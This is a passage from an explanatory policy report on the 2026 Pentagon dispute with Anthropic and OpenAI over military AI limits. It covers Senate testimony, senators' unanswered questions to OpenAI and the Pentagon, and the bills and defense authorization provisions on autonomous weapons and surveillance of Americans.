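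Michael also argued that Anthropic's terms ruled out ordinary military work. He told Senator Gary Peters of Michigan that Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for battlefield management, weapons development, directing interceptions, or targeting an enemy's military infrastructure. Peters pointed out that these limits had not been public, and Michael promised to try to show him the contract. Michael presented OpenAI as one of the partners that had solved the problem, but he didn't claim that its contract permits all four uses.

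He also had in mind competition with China, where suppliers' restrictions do not bind the government as they do in the United States. He told the subcommittee that the Chinese Communist Party can direct its AI industry "to build whatever they want", while the Pentagon has to persuade private companies to help develop its weapons.

These points rest on an argument about democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress, who make the rules for the armed forces and can lose their jobs over them, but nobody elected Amodei or Altman. No one expects the maker of a fighter jet to approve its missions. A chief executive may also know little about the threat behind a classified operation, and a military with several suppliers could end up following several private codes of conduct.

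People who disagree with the Pentagon about much else accept much of this argument. Senator Slotkin told Michael that she did not believe a private company "should get to decide what the rules are". Altman said he respected the democratic process and didn't think surveillance abroad was "up to me to decide". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the OpenAI deal, told The Intercept that it was worrying for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

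The argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to refuse a contract it dislikes, but a weaker reason to punish the company that offered it. A supplier that declines some work isn't governing anyone, and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, as it soon did. The government can also choose to accept limits. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Biden officials had been careless in signing the first Anthropic deals, but Warren (2026) noted in her March letter that the Pentagon agreed to the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons again in July 2025, under Trump.

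Some of the practical points are also weaker than they look. The four prohibitions Michael listed were in Anthropic's existing contract, but by the end of February the company had dropped most of its restrictions and was insisting on two. He also warned the subcommittee that Anthropic "could shut the system off", but the company had told a federal appeals court a month earlier that it had no off switch for models the Pentagon has deployed. Michael also testified that the Pentagon had locked the company out.

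Michael, Altman and Amodei all say they care about civil liberties but disagree mainly over whether existing law is enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). Congress has set few detailed rules for military AI, so under an "any lawful use" standard the Pentagon fills many of the gaps with policies it can rewrite. The Pentagon's argument would be hard to answer if Congress had set those rules, and Slotkin concluded that Congress should supply the "left and right limits". The democratic argument also assumes that voters and their representatives can find out what the government is doing, but the Pentagon has not published the contracts.

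### The senators' questions and the public answers

"Unanswered" in this table means that no public answer from OpenAI or the Pentagon had turned up by 6 December 2026. Either may have replied privately.

| Question | Status | Who answered, and in what form |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI provide the signed contract and its modifications? (Warren) | Partly | OpenAI published eight sentences on its website. The Pentagon released heavily redacted files in a lawsuit. |
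| How did the terms offered to OpenAI and Anthropic differ? (Warren) | Partly | Lewin, on X, called them the same compromise. Altman, on X, said Anthropic wanted specific prohibitions. Neither side released the drafts. |
| Does the contract forbid analyzing purchased data on Americans? (Wyden) | Partly | OpenAI published the March clause on its website, with "intentionally" and "deliberate" left undefined. |
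| Does a later search of incidentally collected data count as "deliberate"? (Warren) | Unanswered | |
| Does the Pentagon analyze bulk commercial data with AI? (Warren) | Unanswered | Mulligan denied on X that it has the authority, but she doesn't speak for the Pentagon. |
| Will OpenAI extend the deal to intelligence agencies? (Warren) | Partly | Altman, on X: only with a contract modification. Mulligan, on X: she would want to, with the right safeguards. |
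| Does the contract bar use in immigration enforcement? (Warren) | Unanswered | |
| Will the Pentagon change Directive 3000.09? (Warren) | Partly | Michael, in testimony: it "absolutely needs updating". |
| Does the contract require a human to supervise autonomous strikes? (Warner and colleagues) | Partly | OpenAI told Amnesty by letter that the contract rules out directing autonomous weapons. The published clause is conditional. |
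| Has anyone trained or tested the models for autonomous warfare or bulk surveillance? (Warner and colleagues) | Unanswered | |
| What can cleared staff see, and can they warn uncleared executives? (Warren; Warner and colleagues) | Unanswered | OpenAI told Amnesty only that embedded staff "will provide oversight". |
| Would OpenAI cut off access after a breach? (Warren) | Partly | OpenAI, on its website: it could terminate. OpenAI, by letter to Amnesty: it would work with the Pentagon to "remediate". |
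| Can OpenAI intervene in military decisions? (Warner and colleagues) | Partly | Altman, in a leaked remark to staff: it doesn't make "operational decisions". |
| Would OpenAI report misuse to Congress, and does the contract let it? (Warner and colleagues) | Unanswered | |
| Did the military use Claude in Iran after moving to ban it? (Warren) | Answered: yes | Davies, in Senate testimony that Kelly quoted. Michael didn't dispute it in his own testimony. |

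## What Congress did next

By the summer, OpenAI's terms were no longer unusual. The Pentagon's 1 May agreements for "lawful operational use" also included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, the startup Reflection, and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. According to MeriTalk, the agreements cover classified networks at Impact Level 6, for information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for highly restricted classified data.

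The Pentagon said having several suppliers would prevent "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company. Having several suppliers also weakens any limit that a single company sets. If OpenAI's model refuses to trace the phones at a protest, an analyst may be able to give the task to another company's model, so OpenAI could enforce its red lines perfectly without preventing the search. A rule that covers every supplier has to come from the Pentagon or Congress.

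### Warren's July letters

On 6 July Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth again, and to the heads of the seven companies other than OpenAI. Many of her questions repeated those from March, but she also asked Hegseth whether the eight contracts were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies terms it had not offered Anthropic in February. Such an offer would undercut the State Department official's claim that OpenAI accepted the same compromise Anthropic rejected.

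She also asked how the Pentagon decides which model to use for a task and how it compares the accuracy of different suppliers' models. She asked whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", the gap critics had found in OpenAI's March wording. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. The letter doesn't allege that he influenced the award.

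In her July letter to the seven companies, Warren (2026) requested the signed contracts and asked ten further questions, including whether the agreement allows the Pentagon to use the technology for "lethal autonomous weapons". She had not asked Altman this directly in March, and OpenAI did not get the question in July either because it was not one of the seven.

Warren set a deadline of 20 July. No public reply from Hegseth or any of the companies had turned up by 6 December.

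### The bills

In May, Senator Slotkin told the Pentagon's Emil Michael that Congress should set the limits on military AI. Within weeks, she and several colleagues proposed such limits. The table lists the main bills with public details.

| Bill | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand, S. 4656, 2 June | Would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, among other rules | Referred to the Armed Services Committee, which left the targeting ban out of its defense bill |
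| Kelly, S. 4682, 4 June | Commanders must be able to supervise or stop a weapon; an independent office must certify the most autonomous ones | Referred to the same committee, which put much of it in the defense bill |
| Schiff, S. 4697, 8 June | A named commander controls each use of force; detailed bans on surveillance with AI | Referred to the same committee, which adopted less specific surveillance terms |
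| Coons and Reed, 8 June | Human judgment, a manual shutoff, and no mass surveillance of people inside the United States | Main basis for the AI rules in the Senate defense bill |
| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, 17 July | No intentionally lethal strike by an AI weapon without human oversight; missile defense exempt | Introduced in the House |

Slotkin had her own bill, according to the Arms Control Association. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act, the law Hegseth had threatened to use to take Claude without its restrictions. No record found by 6 December shows that the amendment became part of any bill. The House instead voted in July to extend the act through 2031, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

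Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), requires that a commander or operator be able to understand a weapon and to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each target. Several of these requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design", so the Pentagon could argue that a weapon designed to work unsupervised is exempt from them.

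The bill's certification rule is stronger. The Pentagon could not field a weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision until its director of operational test and evaluation had certified it. Testers would first have to jam the weapon's signals or feed it false ones. The bill would also re-establish a central office to prevent civilian harm, after Hegseth cut the existing ones.

Coons and Reed, the senior Democrats on the defense spending subcommittee and the Armed Services Committee, wrote a bill that the Pentagon could more easily accept. The *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026) opens with a policy of using AI "to the fullest extent practicable". The bill text would require operators to keep a way to switch off a system that shows "unintended or illegal behavior" (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026).

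That requirement might not be permanent. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that the bill calls for human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Amodei had similarly defended Anthropic's limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough. For people who object on principle to a machine choosing whom to kill, the bill would only delay what they oppose.

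The House bill comes closer to their view. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, introduced it with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Beyer said no machine should have the power to decide to kill a human being "on its own". But the bill's operative standard is again "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in Directive 3000.09. The difference is that the requirement would become federal law, which the Pentagon could not rewrite by itself, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

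Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes furthest. It covers even weapon systems in which AI only ranks or recommends targets, and it makes a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI contributed. It also holds the Pentagon to its ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". OpenAI said its contract contained a similar freezing clause, but critics could not find one in the published text.

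### Closing the gap on purchased data

OpenAI's contract can restrict what the Pentagon does with OpenAI's models, but it can't stop the Pentagon from buying a dataset, searching it with ordinary software or giving it to another company's model. The parties can also change the contract without telling anyone, and people in the dataset have no obvious way to enforce the contract's terms.

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would restrict the purchase itself. Senator Wyden has sponsored it since 2021. The House passed a version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. That version would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from giving "anything of value" for records about people that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. In the earlier example, the Army intelligence unit could not buy the phone location records, so the analyst would have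 nothing to load into a model and nobody would need to decide whether a search was "deliberate".

The 2024 version also has a gap. It covers the intelligence services and the police, but military commands outside the intelligence community might still be free to buy data. One such command, US Special Operations Command, bought location data from a Muslim prayer app.

Schiff's bill would regulate the use of AI across the whole Pentagon. Without a warrant or similar authority, nobody there could use AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of tracking the past, present or future location of anyone in the United States, including with data from brokers. Because the ban covers outcomes, the Pentagon could not defend a search of Americans' movements by saying that it was looking for somebody else, a defense that OpenAI's contract does not rule out.

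The bill also defines personal data to include anything that someone could reasonably link to a person's device, even if the seller has removed the names. This would counter the argument that an advertising ID doesn't identify anyone.

The drafting needs work. The clause on buying data appears in a list of things the Pentagon may not use AI to do, so a contracting officer who bought a dataset without AI might not violate it. The clause on combining data from different sources refers to the wrong paragraphs. One ban is probably too broad, since it would stop the military from using AI to infer the religion or ethnicity of "an individual" anywhere, including a member of a sectarian militia abroad.

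Such limits would make counterintelligence harder, too. The Army analyst in the example was also looking for a foreign intelligence officer, and Schiff's bill would require a court order for that search as well. The analyst could get an order if there were already a suspect, but it would be harder to get one for a search meant to find a suspect. Defenders of data purchases would say that foreign governments could keep buying the same records while American agencies could not.

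A third approach is to ban brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to anyone, as a bill reintroduced in 2024 by Warren, Wyden and two colleagues would do. The case for it became stronger in May 2026, when Warren, Wyden and Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, released information confirming that foreign adversaries use commercial location data to target American troops in war zones (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). The danger to troops may persuade lawmakers who don't worry about the Pentagon's own purchases.

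### The defense authorization bill

Most of these bills had little chance of passing alone. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy each year, is one of the few bills Congress treats as essential. For that reason, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls it a key vehicle for AI legislation.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on 10 June. Its Republican majority accepted AI rules based largely on the Coons-Reed bill, although no Republican had signed the March letters. The committee says the defense bill puts the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment and testing, a list of prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) credits Kelly with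 the requirement of "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

The committee's text requires that human operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must also keep records of how it selected its targets, according to the Arms Control Association. Those records would help investigators after an incident like the strike on the school in Minab, where nobody outside the military knows what the software contributed. But the Pentagon's budget request proposes a two-thirds cut to the office that would judge the testing.

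The bill could also give OpenAI's contract more force. The published clause stops a model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". A statute requiring manual control as a fail-safe would create such a requirement. However, OpenAI says the contract refers to the law as it stood in February 2026, so the statute might not affect the clause, though it would still bind the Pentagon.

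Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarizes the surveillance provision in the committee's bill as a ban on using AI to "monitor, track, profile or target" individuals in the United States. The ban may be weaker than it sounds, since the Arms Control Association found the text less specific than the other Democratic proposals. The bill and OpenAI's contract would also protect different groups of people. A foreign student in Chicago would be protected only by the bill, and an American living in Berlin only by the contract.

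The bill does less to address the punishment of Anthropic. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) presents his proposal as a response to Pentagon attempts "to blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies". The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists sections on competition in AI procurement and on "information relating to supply chain risk", but no heading mentions retaliation against a supplier.

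Sen. Elissa Slotkin voted against the whole bill in committee. In her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), she claimed credit for the "first-ever guardrails on DoD AI use" but objected to authorizing $1.15 trillion without addressing the war in Iran.

The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon. It gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, and requires procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force. An amendment also covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. That goes further than the current directive and would include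 a chatbot that suggests targets but isn't part of a weapon.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) adds that the House committee's bill requires training to help operators question or override an AI system's output. Neither the Arms Control Association nor Basumallik and colleagues describe any limit on domestic surveillance in the House text.

The House passed its defense authorization bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (The Intercept, 2026). The next day, the Senate withdrew a motion to begin debating its own bill (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's bill, S. 4784. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the military spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still cited S. 4784. In early December, the House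 Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* listed no compromise text.

The latest versions are therefore the ones from June and July. The committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting and Schiff's more specific surveillance rules, but kept a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Nobody outside the negotiations can yet tell what else will be cut. In many years, the leaders of the two committees settle their differences in private and bring both chambers a single text in December. The surveillance clause seems especially likely to be dropped in such talks if the House has no matching clause. Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will expire.

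### What each tool has produced

Some reporting duties were already law before the dispute. Basumallik and colleagues list three that cover autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys, and give unclassified notice within 30 days when it waives the directive's requirements.

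These duties may soon matter because President Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. If Hegseth changed it, the committees were entitled to an explanation, whether or not the public heard about the change. None of the three duties covers surveillance or requires the Pentagon to hand over its contracts with AI companies. The Senate bill has a section on reporting about other transaction agreements, the type OpenAI signed, which could help.

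Last year's defense act also ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems with highly consequential uses might have fewer users than that. One example is a tool for a small group of targeting officers or intelligence analysts.

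The same act created a steering committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for more advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the committee had met, but it must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027. In March, OpenAI promised a working group on privacy and national security, but that promise has no deadline that Congress can enforce. Nothing public shows that the group has met or who belongs to it.

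Altman's contacts with Congress have been just as hard to assess. He returned to Washington in June and July, but OpenAI published no new contract language after either trip.

| Tool | How lawmakers have used it | Result by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Wyden, Warren and Warner's group wrote in March; Warren wrote again in July | No public reply to any of them |
| Hearing | Senators questioned Hegseth, Michael and the Pentagon's chief information officer | Confirmation that the military used Claude in Iran; Michael's statement that Directive 3000.09 "needs updating" |
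| Subpoena | No committee is known to have issued one | Nothing |
| Reporting duty | Earlier defense acts require reports on autonomous weapons | Reports go to the committees; none on OpenAI's models has become public |
| Spending limit | The Senate bill would restrict travel money for Michael's office | Not law, and no heading in the bill ties money to releasing the AI contracts |
| Statute | At least six separate bills, plus the defense bill | The House has passed its defense bill; nothing is law |

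Hearings have produced the most information for the least effort, because witnesses have to respond. But senators have spent most of their time in them on Anthropic. A spending limit may be the most promising tool they have not tried on the contracts. Congress often withholds part of an office's budget until the office delivers a document, and officials usually find that harder to ignore than a letter.

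So far, the most contract text has come from outside Congress's inquiry altogether, through The Intercept's records lawsuit.
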